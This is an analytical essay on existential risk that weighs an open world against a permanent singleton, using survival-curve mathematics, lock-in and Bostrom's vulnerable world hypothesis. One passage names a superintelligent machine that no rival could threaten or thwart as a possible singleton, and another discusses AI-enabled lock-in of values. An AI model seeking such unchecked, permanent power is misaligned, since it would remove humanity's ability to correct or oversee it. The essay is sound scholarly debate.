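# Does a permanent single world authority maximize humanity's chance of long-run survival?

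## The choice between an open world and a permanent single authority

Existential risks are events that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future. Writers on the subject have long asked whether many independent powers can share a world indefinitely without one of them destroying everyone, on purpose or by accident. One proposed remedy is a single permanent world authority, strong enough to stop anyone from building or using anything that could cause human extinction. But whoever founds such an authority may also fix its values permanently, and those values may be worse than the ones a freer world would have reached.

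A simplified example shows why the choice is difficult. One option is an open world, which has several independent top-level powers whose values can still change. Its hazard, the probability of extinction in a given century if humanity has survived to the start of that century, is 1%. The other option is a world under one authority, where the hazard is close to zero but life is somewhat worse and nobody can ever change the authority's values.

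*Beyond Existential Risk* (MacAskill and Assadi, 2026) describes a similar case called Strong World Government. In it, small terrorist groups have acquired bioweapons that could kill everyone on Earth. If the world's governments form a strong world government, the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century falls from 1% to 0%, but the new order is more authoritarian and less diverse, which makes civilization worth 5% less at every later time. MacAskill and Assadi judge the world government the worse option, and their numbers support this. If an open world that survives is worth 100, the open world has an expected value of 99, compared with 95 for the world government.

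But their 1% is the risk for a single century. If the risk stayed at 1% every century, humanity would last only another 100 centuries on average, according to a passage from Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020) quoted in the essay *What is existential security?*. By comparison, a 5% loss from a future that might last millions of years looks small. The choice therefore depends heavily on whether the danger recurs.

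### What counts as a singleton

Such an authority is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) took from set theory, where it means a set with one member. *What is a Singleton?* defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and it has effective control over the major features of its domain, including taxation and the allocation of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not qualify if independent space colonies were within its reach. Many singletons could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

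The obvious form of singleton is a world government, which could be a democratic republic or a dictatorship. A superintelligent machine could also be a singleton if no rival could threaten it or thwart its plans. It might do so little beyond guaranteeing security that people hardly noticed it from day to day. Some singletons would have no ruler. If all sufficiently advanced cultures came to accept the same basic values, those values and the people who hold them would together form an "agency" in Bostrom's broad sense.

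A moral code with effective enforcement could also produce a singleton, if it is detailed enough to steer all of society towards common goals. Followers of the code give one another preferential treatment. Once enough people have adopted it and can check on one another's compliance, joining benefits even those who dislike the code, and it may spread to everyone.

These arrangements can all solve global coordination problems, such as arms races, that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. But Bostrom allows that a singleton could be good, bad or neutral. It could also contain many groups with conflicting goals, as a liberal democracy does, and its inhabitants or their representatives could decide its aims.

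A single world authority would not necessarily be permanent. Bostrom wrote only that a singleton *might* be perpetually stable, if surveillance, mind control and other security technologies develop in a way that lets it prevent every internal challenge. He also thought it more likely than not that life originating on Earth would eventually form a singleton. If he was right, the open world is temporary, and the practical question is which singleton will replace it and when.

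### Lock-in

The unchangeable values in the example are a case of lock-in. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) studies how advanced AI could make institutions last for millions of years. It defines a feature of the long-run future as locked in at a particular time if there was notable uncertainty about it before then and a much smaller set of outcomes has any serious probability afterwards. These are the probabilities an imaginary observer would assign after watching millions of similar civilizations run their course, so a lock-in could happen without anyone alive noticing.

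Human extinction is a lock-in by this standard. Values are locked in when powerful actors, who might once have adopted many different outlooks, all hold outlooks from a much smaller set and are very unlikely to adopt any outside it. A lock-in need not last forever. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman include one that lasts a billion years and ends when the civilization meets aliens, as long as it makes a substantial difference to how good the future is.

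Ord had earlier described lock-in as the point where key aspects of a civilization's future become "almost impossible to change", but this leaves unclear for whom change must be almost impossible. Suppose machines police the whole world, and their designers made them averse to any amendment of its constitution. The machines could amend it but never will, so it is hard to say whether the constitution is locked in under Ord's description. It is clearly locked in under the definition in *AGI and Lock-in*, because a well-informed observer can predict the outcome.

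Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman admit that this definition has a drawback. It covers both a founder's rash decree and the settled opinion of a society that has reflected for ages and remains willing to change its mind, but very probably won't. Anyone deciding whether to accept a lock-in would care a good deal about which of these they would get.

A singleton need not lock in its values. An institution could resist all change except from a few endorsed sources, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. Such a singleton would permanently shut out rivals but still let its citizens revise its goals.

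Values can also become fixed without a single world authority. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think this might happen by default in a world where technology has stopped advancing, people no longer die of old age, and AI systems pursue any goal with equal reliability and skill, because the usual causes of moral change would be gone. MacAskill and Assadi suggest that if a group that holds a star system can defend it against a much stronger attacker, the first division of the stars could last indefinitely, and each group's values would last with its territory. Such a world would no longer be open, even though it would have many independent powers.

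Like the risk of extinction, the risk of lock-in accumulates over time. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman observe that if a society has some fixed chance each year of falling into a stable state, it should expect to end up in one given enough time. A world that stays open century after century therefore risks lock-in as well as extinction, and a state it locks in by accident could be worse than the one a founder would have chosen.

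### Two rules for choosing

Bostrom's rule for such decisions, maxipok, is to maximize the probability of an "OK outcome" when pursuing the impartial good. An OK outcome is any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe, which is either the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or the permanent and drastic loss of its potential for a good future. Ord's definition explicitly includes unrecoverable dystopia. A permanent global totalitarian regime is therefore an existential catastrophe even if it kills nobody, and so is a future in which evolutionary pressure has irreversibly eliminated everything of value.

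Bostrom offered maxipok as "a rule of thumb or a prima facie suggestion". For that reason, one reader replying to *Against Maxipok*, the shorter forum version of MacAskill and Assadi's article, objected to calling maxipok false. The reader argued that a heuristic should be judged by how often it gives good answers compared with the alternatives.

A stricter rule, the survival-only rule, would maximize the probability of avoiding extinction and ignore how good the surviving world is. MacAskill and Assadi formulate a version of it, Max-PS, under which one should maximize the probability that human-originating civilization survives. AI systems that had replaced humanity would count as survival. They present Max-PS as what would follow if only extinction had lasting effects, with dictatorships eventually falling and values drifting.

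They reject the view that every regime fades, which wouldn't help defenders of a permanent singleton anyway. If every regime fades, the singleton will too, and its protection will end. Its defenders need another reason to disregard quality, and the most obvious is that every other good depends on survival.

The two rules can lead to opposite conclusions about the same singleton. Suppose a singleton eliminates the risk of extinction but keeps nearly everyone in misery permanently. It is the best available option under the survival-only rule, but under maxipok founding it is itself a catastrophe, because doing so replaces a 1% chance of catastrophe each century with a certain one now.

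With a mild singleton the rules agree. A loss of 5% is not drastic, so both favour the world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, and the objection to it comes from expected value. They split the expected gain from an action into two parts:

(P_x − P_b) × K_b + P_x × (K_x − K_b)

Here P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, K is the expected value of a future that avoids one, x marks the action, and b marks the baseline of doing nothing useful. The left-hand part is the action's existential impact, and the right-hand part is its trajectory impact. If bioterrorism is the only danger, the world government's existential impact is (1 − 0.99) × 100, a gain of 1. Its trajectory impact is 1 × (95 − 100), a loss of 5. Someone who follows maxipok considers only the existential impact.

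How often the rules conflict depends on how bad lock-ins tend to be. One reply to *Against Maxipok* suggests that most lock-ins that lead away from the best outcomes make the future less than 10% as good as it would have been without them, and so are themselves existential catastrophes. The commenter offers this as an intuition, without an estimate to support it. If it is correct, few singletons with badly chosen, permanent values would be acceptable under maxipok.

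### Risks that recur and risks that come once

A hazard of 1% per century is a recurring risk, or state risk. It comes with being in a certain condition and accumulates for as long as the condition lasts. *State vs. step risk*, a reference entry that credits the distinction to Bostrom, gives the example of asteroids. Unless someone deflects it, an asteroid of a given size is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029 because the exposure is longer. A step risk, or transition risk, comes from moving into a new condition, and its size does not generally depend on how long the move takes.

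Bostrom warns that founding a singleton could be costly and dangerous, above all if one nation tried to do it by force while others still had significant power. Here, the transition risk is the one-off probability that the attempt ends in extinction. The residual hazard is the risk of extinction that remains each century once the singleton exists.

In *Survivorship curves and existential risk*, Sandberg (2017) drew survival curves for the human species like those actuaries draw for individuals. With the probability of survival on a logarithmic scale, a constant hazard appears as a straight downward line and a one-off risk as a vertical drop. A transition with a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone reduces the probability of survival about as much as ten centuries at 1% risk per century. After that, the world with the lower recurring risk is more likely to have survived. Sandberg concludes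 that a risky transition that lowers the recurring risk is better made early, provided that haste does not make the transition itself more dangerous.

Nearly all of the 1% hazard per century would have to come from human activity. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024), an economic model of technology and catastrophe, cites an estimate that humanity's natural hazard is below one in 870,000 per year, or roughly one in 8,700 per century.

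Human-made risks are hard to classify as either one-off or steady. Physicists invented nuclear weapons once, but the weapons have been dangerous every year since. A long series of new technologies, each with its own one-off risk, would look much like a steady hazard, but the series would end when the inventions ran out or someone stopped them.

The distinction between recurring and one-off risks matters because the case for a singleton starts from a danger that recurs. *State vs. step risk* argues that most existential risk comes from one-off steps, because most of it is human-made and human-made risks tend to be step risks. Nuclear weapons are a reason to distrust that inference, since they are human-made but pose a risk for as long as they exist. But according to *Superintelligence 27*, a set of reading-group notes on Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom judged that the recurring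 risks of the world before advanced AI are low relative to the one-off risk of creating it. If most of the danger lies in a few steps, an open world that gets through them is fairly safe without a singleton.

### The argument in premises

The argument for accepting the singleton has three premises and a conclusion.

1. The hazard persists in an open world. While several independent powers exist, the chance of extinction per century never falls far enough or fast enough, and cumulative survival, the probability of getting through every century up to a given date, shrinks towards zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give the exact condition for escaping this fate: the risk, added up over all future time, must come to a finite total.

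2. A singleton can end the hazard. It must bring the residual hazard down to almost nothing and hold it there for as long as humanity might otherwise last. If it can, then over a long enough span any transition risk short of certain extinction is worth running, because some chance of lasting survival beats none.

3. Survival comes first. Of two courses, the better is the one with the higher probability of survival, however much worse the surviving world may be. This is the survival-only rule. A follower of maxipok would accept the premise only for surviving worlds that are not existential catastrophes themselves.

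4. Therefore humanity should accept the singleton, even one whose values are worse than an open world's and can never change. The premises give no reason to prefer fixed values as such, so the conclusion reaches that far only if no equally safe singleton would leave its values open to revision.

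## How per-century risk adds up over the long run

The argument's first premise is about repeated risk. To last two centuries, humanity must survive the first and then the second, so the chances of surviving each one multiply. If h_1 is the hazard in the first century, h_2 the hazard in the second and so on, cumulative survival after t centuries is:

S(t) = (1 − h_1) × (1 − h_2) × … × (1 − h_t)

*The expected value of the long-term future* (Sittler 2018) builds a model of humanity's prospects on this formula, starting from unpublished work by Ord. Each hazard is conditional on survival so far, so multiplying is correct even when one century's dangers affect the next. No factor can exceed 1, so S(t) never rises. In *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, Ord likewise observes that the chance humanity still exists can only decline with time. But it could level off before it reaches zero.

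### A constant hazard

If the hazard h is the same in every century, the formula becomes S(t) = (1 − h)^t. Adding up S(t) over all future centuries gives the expected number of full centuries survived, (1 − h)/h.

| Hazard per century | Expected full centuries survived | Chance of surviving 100 centuries | Chance of surviving 1,000 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | about 1 in 5 billion | effectively zero |
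| 1% | 99 | 37% | about 1 in 23,000 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 90% | 37% |

For a 1% hazard, the table has 99 centuries rather than the average of 100 given earlier because it doesn't count the century in which extinction happens.

Even a very low risk of extinction adds up over the time spans in this debate. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly another billion years, or ten million centuries. If the risk is one in a million per century, humanity's chance of lasting that long is about 1 in 22,000.

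Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, uses this arithmetic to challenge a calculation by Bostrom. Bostrom supposed that a billion people could live on Earth at any one time for a billion years, which makes about 10^16 future lives. Lowering existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point would then be worth at least 100 million lives. Thorstad objects that this works only if the reduction applies to the cumulative risk over the whole billion years. The risk must stay under two in a million in every century for humanity to have even a one-in-100-million chance of lasting that long. Many writers on existential risk put this century's risk at 15% to 20%, roughly 100,000 times higher. Any claim that humanity will survive over the long run, with or without a singleton, therefore implies that the risk in each century will be extremely low.

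### When survival levels off

*Survival Strategies* (2008) points out that if the risk per century stays constant at any level above zero, the chance of surviving forever is zero. But the risk might fall over time. As long as it is below 1 in every century, humanity has some chance of surviving indefinitely if and only if the risks over all centuries add up to a finite total, which is Trammell and Aschenbrenner's condition.

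The proof uses the fact that 1 − h is never more than e^(−h). The cumulative chance of survival is therefore never more than e raised to minus the sum of the hazards, so if that sum grows without limit, the chance of survival goes to zero. If the sum is finite, there is some century after which the remaining hazards add up to less than one half. The chance of extinction after that century cannot exceed their sum, so if humanity survives that long, it has at least an even chance of never going extinct. Its chance of surviving that long is above zero because it is the product of a finite number of factors that are all above zero.

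Statisticians use the same test for lifetimes in general. *Is there a cap on longevity?* (2021) states that, in continuous time, the probability of survival tends to zero only if the accumulated hazard tends to infinity. Otherwise, some probability of long-term survival remains, which statisticians sometimes call the cure fraction.

The hazard therefore has to fall towards zero, and it has to fall fast enough. Suppose it starts at 1% and follows one of two paths. On the slow path it is 1/100 in the first century, 1/101 in the second, 1/102 in the third and so on, eventually shrinking in proportion to 1/t. On the fast path it is 1/10², 1/11², 1/12² and so on, eventually shrinking in proportion to 1/t².

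| Century | Hazard, slow path | Cumulative survival, slow path | Hazard, fast path | Cumulative survival, fast path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 99% | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.92% | 91% | 0.28% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.50% | 50% | 0.008% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 0.09% | 9% | 0.0001% | 90% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 1% | 0.000001% | 90% |

The probability of surviving t centuries is 99/(99 + t) on the slow path, which falls toward zero as t grows, while on the fast path it never drops below 90%. Sandberg and Armstrong (2012), in *Indefinite survival through backup copies*, give the general rule that if risk falls in proportion to 1/t^α, total risk is bounded only when α is greater than 1. The slow path is the boundary case, α = 1, so its total risk grows without limit.

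On the slow path, the chance of surviving forever is zero, yet the expected number of centuries survived is infinite, because the sum 99/100 + 99/101 + 99/102 and so on grows without limit. If we count only the first ten million centuries, humanity would survive about 1,140 centuries on average on the slow path and about nine million on the fast one.

A hazard that halves every century falls faster than either. If it starts at 10%, humanity's chance of lasting forever is 0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × …, or about 81%. *Survival Strategies* has a convenient shortcut for such cases. If each period's risk is a fixed fraction b of the previous one's, the whole infinite future is as dangerous as 1/(1 − b) periods at the starting level. With b equal to one half, that is two centuries at 10%, and 0.9² is 81%. (Strictly, the quantity that shrinks by the fraction b is the logarithm of the survival probability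 and not the hazard, but for small risks they are nearly the same.)

The risk per century could also stop falling at some low level. If it halved each century until it reached 0.01% and then stayed there, the per-century risks would add up without limit and the chance of survival would approach zero, though only over a million years or so.

Sandberg and Armstrong show how both things might happen to anything that protects itself with backup copies. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of destruction per century, independently of the others, and someone promptly replaces any that are lost. The chance of losing every copy in the same century is then one in 10,000 with two copies and one in a million with three. To have a chance of lasting forever, the number of copies need only grow with the logarithm of time. Keeping one copy for the first 90 centuries, two for the next 900, three for the next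 9,000 and so on gives those periods total risks of 0.9, 0.09, 0.009 and so on. These add up to 1, which leaves about a 37% chance (e⁻¹) of lasting forever.

Settlements around different stars might serve as copies of civilization in this sense. But Sandberg and Armstrong expect that in practice most of the danger will come from events that destroy every copy at once. If that shared risk never falls towards zero, civilization cannot survive indefinitely, however many copies it has.

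### What a cut in risk is worth

The survival formula can also be used to value a reduction in risk. Thorstad (2022) does this in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* with what he calls the Simple Model, which he credits to Ord and to Thomas Adamczewski (the name under which later writers cite Sittler). The model assumes that every century of human existence has the same value v, that the hazard h never changes, and that every existential catastrophe is an extinction, after which there is no further value. The expected value of the future is then v × (1 − h)/h.

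Now suppose somebody cuts this century's hazard by a fraction f and leaves later centuries as they were. The chance of getting through this century rises by f × h. If humanity does get through, it has this century's value plus an expected v × (1 − h)/h afterwards, which comes to v/h. The gain is therefore:

f × h × v/h = f × v

If the hazard is the same every century, halving it for one century adds half a century's value, however high the hazard is. At 20%, halving it raises the probability of reaching a future worth five centuries by ten percentage points. At 2%, halving it raises the probability of reaching a future worth fifty centuries by one percentage point. Removing this century's risk completely would add just one century's value. These gains matter, but Sittler, following Ord, notes that halving this century's risk might require people to give up new technologies or live under much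 stronger surveillance.

This result depends on v staying the same, but Thorstad also works out what happens if value grows. If the Nth century from now is worth N times as much as this one (linear growth), cutting this century's risk by a fraction f is worth f × v/h. If it is worth N² times as much (quadratic growth), the cut is worth roughly 2 × f × v/h² when h is small. With a 20% hazard, cutting the risk by a tenth is worth half a century at today's value under linear growth and 4.5 centuries under quadratic growth. With a 0.2% hazard, the same cut is worth 50 centuries under linear growth and nearly 50,000 under quadratic growth. Temporary protection can therefore be extremely valuable if the future improves quickly, but mainly in a world that is already fairly safe.

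If someone could cut the hazard by a fraction f in every century, the gain would be f/(1 − f) × v/h. The table gives this gain, in centuries of constant value, for several values of f.

| Cut in the hazard | Gain if the hazard is 20% | Gain if the hazard is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Halved for this century | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Eliminated for this century | 1 | 1 |
| Eliminated for the next 100 centuries | 100 | 100 |
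| Halved permanently | 5 | 100 |
| Cut by 90% permanently | 45 | 900 |
| Eliminated permanently | no limit | no limit |

In *High risk, low reward*, a later version of his paper, Thorstad says of the last row that he knows of no proposed intervention that could eliminate existential risk for all time. A permanent singleton is at least a candidate, which is most of its appeal. An institution that removed all risk for N centuries and then collapsed would add exactly N centuries to humanity's expected future.

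In MacAskill and Assadi's bioterrorism case, whether a world government improves the expected future depends on how long its protection lasts. Suppose the 1% risk recurs every century and the government removes it for only one century. The expected future is then 100 centuries at 95% of full value, equivalent to 95 centuries at full value, which is worse than the open world's 99. If the government removed the risk for six centuries, with the same permanent 5% loss, the expected future would be 105 centuries at 95%, equivalent to almost 100 at full value and slightly better than the open world's.

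Thorstad concludes instead that permanent cuts are less valuable if the risk is high to begin with. Cutting the hazard by 90% forever adds 900 centuries if the hazard was 1%, but only 45 if it was 20%, because the remaining hazard is still 2%. This is a good objection to any measure that removes a fixed share of the risk. It has less force against a singleton whose remaining hazard depends on how well it works rather than on how dangerous the world was before. If such a singleton lowered the hazard to 0.1%, it would add 995 centuries starting from 20% and 900 starting from 1%.

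But such a singleton would have to deal with nearly every source of danger. In *Three mistakes*, Thorstad criticizes a well-known estimate of the cost of preventing biological catastrophes because it leaves out all the other ways humanity might die out. The most favourable version of the estimate is about 12 cents per year of life saved. With a total hazard of 20% per century from all causes, it rises to $50, because other catastrophes would prevent many of the future lives that the estimate counts. Other risks would likewise reduce the benefit of a world government that could stop only bioterrorism.

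### Other risk profiles

*The Value of Existential Risk Mitigation*, Muñoz Morán's report for the research organization Rethink Priorities, extends the Simple Model to any pattern of risk and value. It divides the future into years instead of centuries and lets a reduction in risk last for any number of years. To get the expected value of the future, it multiplies the value of each year by the chance that humanity survives to the end of it, then adds up the results.

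The time of perils hypothesis holds that hazard is high now but will fall to a very low level if humanity survives the next few centuries. Thorstad thinks it is probably false. In Sittler's example, the hazard is 10% per century for ten centuries and 0.1% after that. Humanity has about a 35% chance of reaching the safe period, and its expected future is about 350 centuries. Halving this century's risk adds roughly 20 centuries, compared with half a century in the Simple Model, because a long, safe period can follow the dangerous one.

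Muñoz Morán also considers a series of "great filters", periods of unusually high risk with safer stretches between them. To compare profiles, he calculates the value of an action that lowers the annual risk by one ten-thousandth of its level, with each year's value held constant:

| Profile | Cut lasts 5 years | Cut lasts 2,000 years |
|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 4 hours | 16 days |
| Time of perils | 3 days | 114 days |
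| Two great filters | 3 days | 140 days |

The figures are amounts of time in a world as good as today's. If the action cuts risk for five years, a second filter lowers its value somewhat, since humanity may survive the first filter and die in the second. If it cuts risk for 2,000 years, a second filter raises its value, presumably because the protection is still working when that filter arrives. This favours a permanent authority over a temporary emergency measure if the dangers keep coming.

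In Muñoz Morán's results, each extra year that a small reduction in risk lasts adds less than the year before, because humanity is less likely to still be around to benefit. This would not apply to a singleton that removed all the risk, because humanity would be certain to survive each protected century. But he suspects that few actions reduce risk for more than 50 years, and that drastic, long-lasting reductions, which a permanent singleton would have to achieve, are rare.

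He also proves that, for every pattern of value growth he considers, the expected value of the future is finite if the hazard settles at any level above zero. The level matters a great deal. In one of his worked examples, the annual risk after the dangerous period is 0.01%, or about 1% per century, the same as in the open world of the simplified example at the start. At that rate, humanity's chance of surviving another million years is less than one in 10^43, so using such a figure for the safe period more or less assumes that a long future is impossible.

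### The singleton's chance of survival

A singleton has its own survival formula. Let q be the transition risk, and s_1, s_2 and so on the residual hazard in each century after the founding. Then:

S(t) = (1 − q) × (1 − s_1) × (1 − s_2) × … × (1 − s_t)

If the world authority is founded later, the result must also be multiplied by the probability of surviving each century before the founding. The formula leaves out the possibility that an attempt to found the authority fails without killing anyone, and the possibility that the authority later breaks up. In both cases humanity again faces the risk of a world without a single authority.

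Suppose the open world faces a 1% risk per century and the singleton faces 0.01%, which is close to the upper limit on natural risk that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite. The open world would then survive for 99 centuries on average.

| Transition risk | The singleton's cumulative survival is higher after | Expected full centuries with the singleton |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11 centuries | 8,999 |
| 50% | 70 centuries | 5,000 |
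| 90% | 232 centuries | 1,000 |
| 99% | 463 centuries | 100 |

On these numbers, even an attempt with a 99% chance of killing everyone gives a slightly longer expected future than leaving the world open. Few people would accept that gamble, but under these assumptions the transition risk matters little, because the open world faces a constant risk each century over a long horizon.

But this singleton's residual hazard is constant, so its chance of survival also falls toward zero, and its chance of lasting a billion years is about one in 10^434. Like an open world, it has a real chance of surviving indefinitely only if its hazards over all time add up to a finite total. Because its hazard is lower, its chance of survival does become an ever larger multiple of the open world's, even as both shrink.

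The transition risk matters much more if the open world's chance of survival levels off above zero. The open world whose hazard starts at 10% and halves each century has an 81% chance of lasting forever. Founding a singleton at the start, with a transition risk above 19%, would make indefinite survival less likely even if the singleton were perfectly safe afterwards. So the second premise's claim, that any transition risk short of certain extinction is worth running, is true only if the open world's chance of survival goes to zero.

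### Uncertainty about the hazard

So far we have assumed that the hazard in each century is known, but nobody knows the hazard of an open world a thousand years from now. This uncertainty changes the long-run result more than one might expect.

Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that the open world has a constant hazard of 1% and that it has no hazard at all. It is tempting to average the two and use 0.5%. With that hazard, humanity would have a 61% chance of surviving 100 centuries and less than a 1% chance of surviving 1,000. But the correct method is to work out survival in each case first and then average the results:

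S(t) = 0.5 × 0.99^t + 0.5 × 1

On these assumptions, humanity's chance of survival is 68% after 100 centuries and 50% after 1,000, and it never falls below 50%. Over such long periods, the dangerous possibility adds almost nothing to that chance, because humanity would almost certainly not survive if it were true.

The economist Martin Weitzman found the same pattern in interest rates. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman 1998) asks how to value the distant effects of projects such as limiting climate change or storing radioactive waste when future rates of return are unknown. The discount factor for a future date is what a dollar paid on that date is worth today. Weitzman argued for averaging the possible discount factors, not the possible rates. Compound interest shrinks the factor faster in the high-rate scenarios, so the lowest-rate scenario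 eventually makes up nearly all of the average. The effective rate therefore declines over time towards the lowest possible rate, which may be zero.

A survival probability shrinks under a constant hazard just as a discount factor shrinks under a constant interest rate, so the same mathematics applies. The averaging needs no economic argument here, because it is how probabilities combine. In the example, the effective hazard is 0.5% in the first century, 0.27% after 100 centuries of survival, and less than one in two million after 1,000. It falls even if the world becomes no safer, because surviving that long is strong evidence that the world was in the safe case all along.

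Sittler similarly argues that if a few things, such as pandemics and wars between major powers, account for most of the risk, a civilization that has survived for a thousand centuries has presumably dealt with them. A constant risk per century is then implausible. It would be more plausible if technology were like Bostrom's urn, which holds an unlimited supply of balls, each an invention that might destroy civilization. Even a limited supply could be deadly. If completing technological development required 500 inventions, each with an independent 1% chance of causing extinction, humanity would have less than a 1% chance of surviving to the end of it.

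The philosopher Nick Beckstead, whom Sittler quotes, thinks it would be overconfident to put humanity's chance of surviving a billion years below 1%. Sittler replies that surviving that long means surviving ten million separate centuries, so a very low probability of surviving them all isn't overconfident. He is right if every century carries some independent risk, but that is in doubt. Someone who gives just 1% credence, or degree of belief, to the safe case, in which the urn runs out while humanity survives, must also give long-run survival about a 1% chance. Beckstead's argument therefore seems stronger.

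However, uncertainty keeps long-run survival above zero only if some definite share of credence goes to cases where the hazards have a finite total. Suppose instead that a person thinks the hazard is constant but could have any value above zero, with smaller values more likely and an average of 1%. *A Computational Analysis of Aberrant Delay Discounting in Psychiatric Disorders*, a paper on how people and animals value delayed rewards, describes Sozou's result that, for a suitable spread of hazards, averaging the exponential declines gives a curve of the form 1/(1 + kt). With an average hazard of 1% and t in centuries, k is 0.01. Survival is then 50% after 100 centuries and about 1% after 10,000, nearly the same as on the slow path described earlier. It declines far more slowly than under a known hazard of 1%, but it still goes to zero.

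Some credence in a hazard that halves every century, or that falls like 1/t², is enough to avoid that result, even if the hazard never reaches zero. The first premise is therefore harder to establish than it looks, because a defender of the singleton has to show that an open world is almost certain, not just likely, never to become safe in this way.

The same uncertainty applies to singletons. Let p_o be the probability that an open world would last indefinitely, p_s the probability that a singleton would, once founded, and q the transition risk. A singleton offers the better chance of indefinite survival only if (1 − q) × p_s is greater than p_o. If an open world has a 50% chance and the transition risk is 10%, the singleton must have at least a 56% chance of lasting once founded.

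The size of the singleton's advantage also depends on how certain the open world's hazard is. If only the next ten million centuries are counted, a singleton with a 10% transition risk and no residual hazard has an expected future of nine million centuries. If the open world's hazard is certainly 1% per century, its expected future is 99 centuries, and the singleton's is about 90,000 times longer. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1% or zero, the open world's expected future is about five million centuries, and the singleton's is less than twice as long.

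## The case that only a single authority can end the risk

An open world is certain to die out eventually only if its yearly risk of extinction never falls fast enough for the sum of those risks over all time to stay finite. Defenders of a single authority therefore have to explain why the danger would continue for as long as power is divided. They give two main reasons. Independent powers often have incentives to create risks that none of them wants, and the more actors who could destroy everyone, the more likely one of them will.

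Bostrom's original case for a singleton is about incentives. Suppose two rival states would both be safer if neither built a new weapon. Each still gains by building it, because it gets an advantage if its rival holds back and avoids being defenceless if its rival doesn't. So both build it. They could sign a treaty, but each would be tempted to cheat, and no higher power could punish it for cheating. A singleton would remove that temptation because one agency would decide for both states.

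Bostrom lists three other problems that a world of independent powers may be unable to solve. A race to colonize space could use up resources that everyone might have shared. A state or small group with a decisive technological lead could use it to harm everyone else. Evolutionary competition could favour ways of life with little value. A singleton could prevent this by changing which traits succeed. These three problems mostly affect how good the future is, so the argument about extinction depends mainly on arms races.

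Independent states sometimes cooperate. They phased out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and treaties are part of the reason only nine states have nuclear weapons. But for a world of independent states to last indefinitely, this kind of cooperation would have to succeed against every extinction-level danger that arises.

### The vulnerable world hypothesis

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) gives a more general argument, using the urn of inventions mentioned earlier. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Humanity has not drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than caution, and it cannot put a ball back.

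His main example is a world with "easy nukes". Making an atomic bomb takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce. Suppose instead that a piece of glass, a piece of metal and a battery had been enough. The physicists who discovered this could not have kept it secret for long, because others would have made the same discovery. No government could have removed all the glass, metal and batteries from circulation. Hardly anyone wants to destroy a city, but if more than one person in a million does, a world of eight billion people contains over 8,000 of them.

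The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, civilization will at some point acquire capabilities that make its devastation extremely likely, unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the semi-anarchic default condition. This condition has three features:

- **Limited preventive policing.** States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing things that more than 99% of the population strongly opposes.
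- **Limited global governance.** The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems, especially when states' vital security interests are involved.
- **Diverse motivations.** Many people and states act largely out of self-interest. A few, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even at a high cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four types of vulnerability.

| Type | What goes wrong | Example | What would help |
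|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Mass destruction becomes so easy that a few malicious people can cause it | Easy nukes | Preventive policing in every country |
| 2a | Powerful actors gain an incentive to use devastating force | Nuclear arsenals that an enemy could destroy by striking first | Global governance |
| 2b | A great many actors each gain from doing slight damage, which adds up to devastation | Global warming several times worse than the real one | Global governance, sometimes with closer policing |
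| 0 | A technology has a hidden danger, and even well-coordinated actors decide to use it | A physics experiment that unexpectedly destroys the planet | More caution, if nobody less cautious follows |

He considers the alternatives inadequate. Stopping all technological progress would itself be an existential catastrophe, because humanity would stagnate permanently. Developing protective technologies before dangerous ones would give humanity more time, but it wouldn't solve the problem if attack remained much easier than defence.

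Changing people's motives would help only a little, since Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual would reduce Type 1 risk by just 5% or 10%. Nobody knows how many malicious people it would take to cause a catastrophe with a future technology. It might take one, ten, or a hundred thousand, and he treats each order of magnitude as roughly equally likely. Halving the number of such people makes a difference only if the number required lies between the old total and the new one. That range is about a third of an order of magnitude, so if the possibilities cover five orders of magnitude, the risk falls by about 6%.

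This leaves policing and governance. Bostrom illustrates the policing with a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones around the neck. Software scans the recordings for signs that somebody is preparing an attack and alerts officers who can intervene. If monitoring cost about $140 per person per year, covering the whole world would take less than 1% of world GDP.

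Policing within states would not be enough if even one state refused to take part. If a single engineered virus could kill billions, a country whose privacy protections were too strong would endanger everyone else. Some authority would have to compel that country to cooperate, and would also have to prevent states from using such weapons themselves. Bostrom concludes that near-total surveillance and effective global governance would together protect civilization from most of its possible vulnerabilities.

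### How far the hypothesis supports a singleton

Bostrom calls the hypothesis a "considerable reason" in favour of these systems, but only a *pro tanto* one, meaning that other considerations could outweigh it. The strength of the reason is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true. He regards its truth as an open question, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false. He deliberately says very little about the drawbacks of surveillance and world government, so he cannot give an overall verdict on whether humanity should build these systems.

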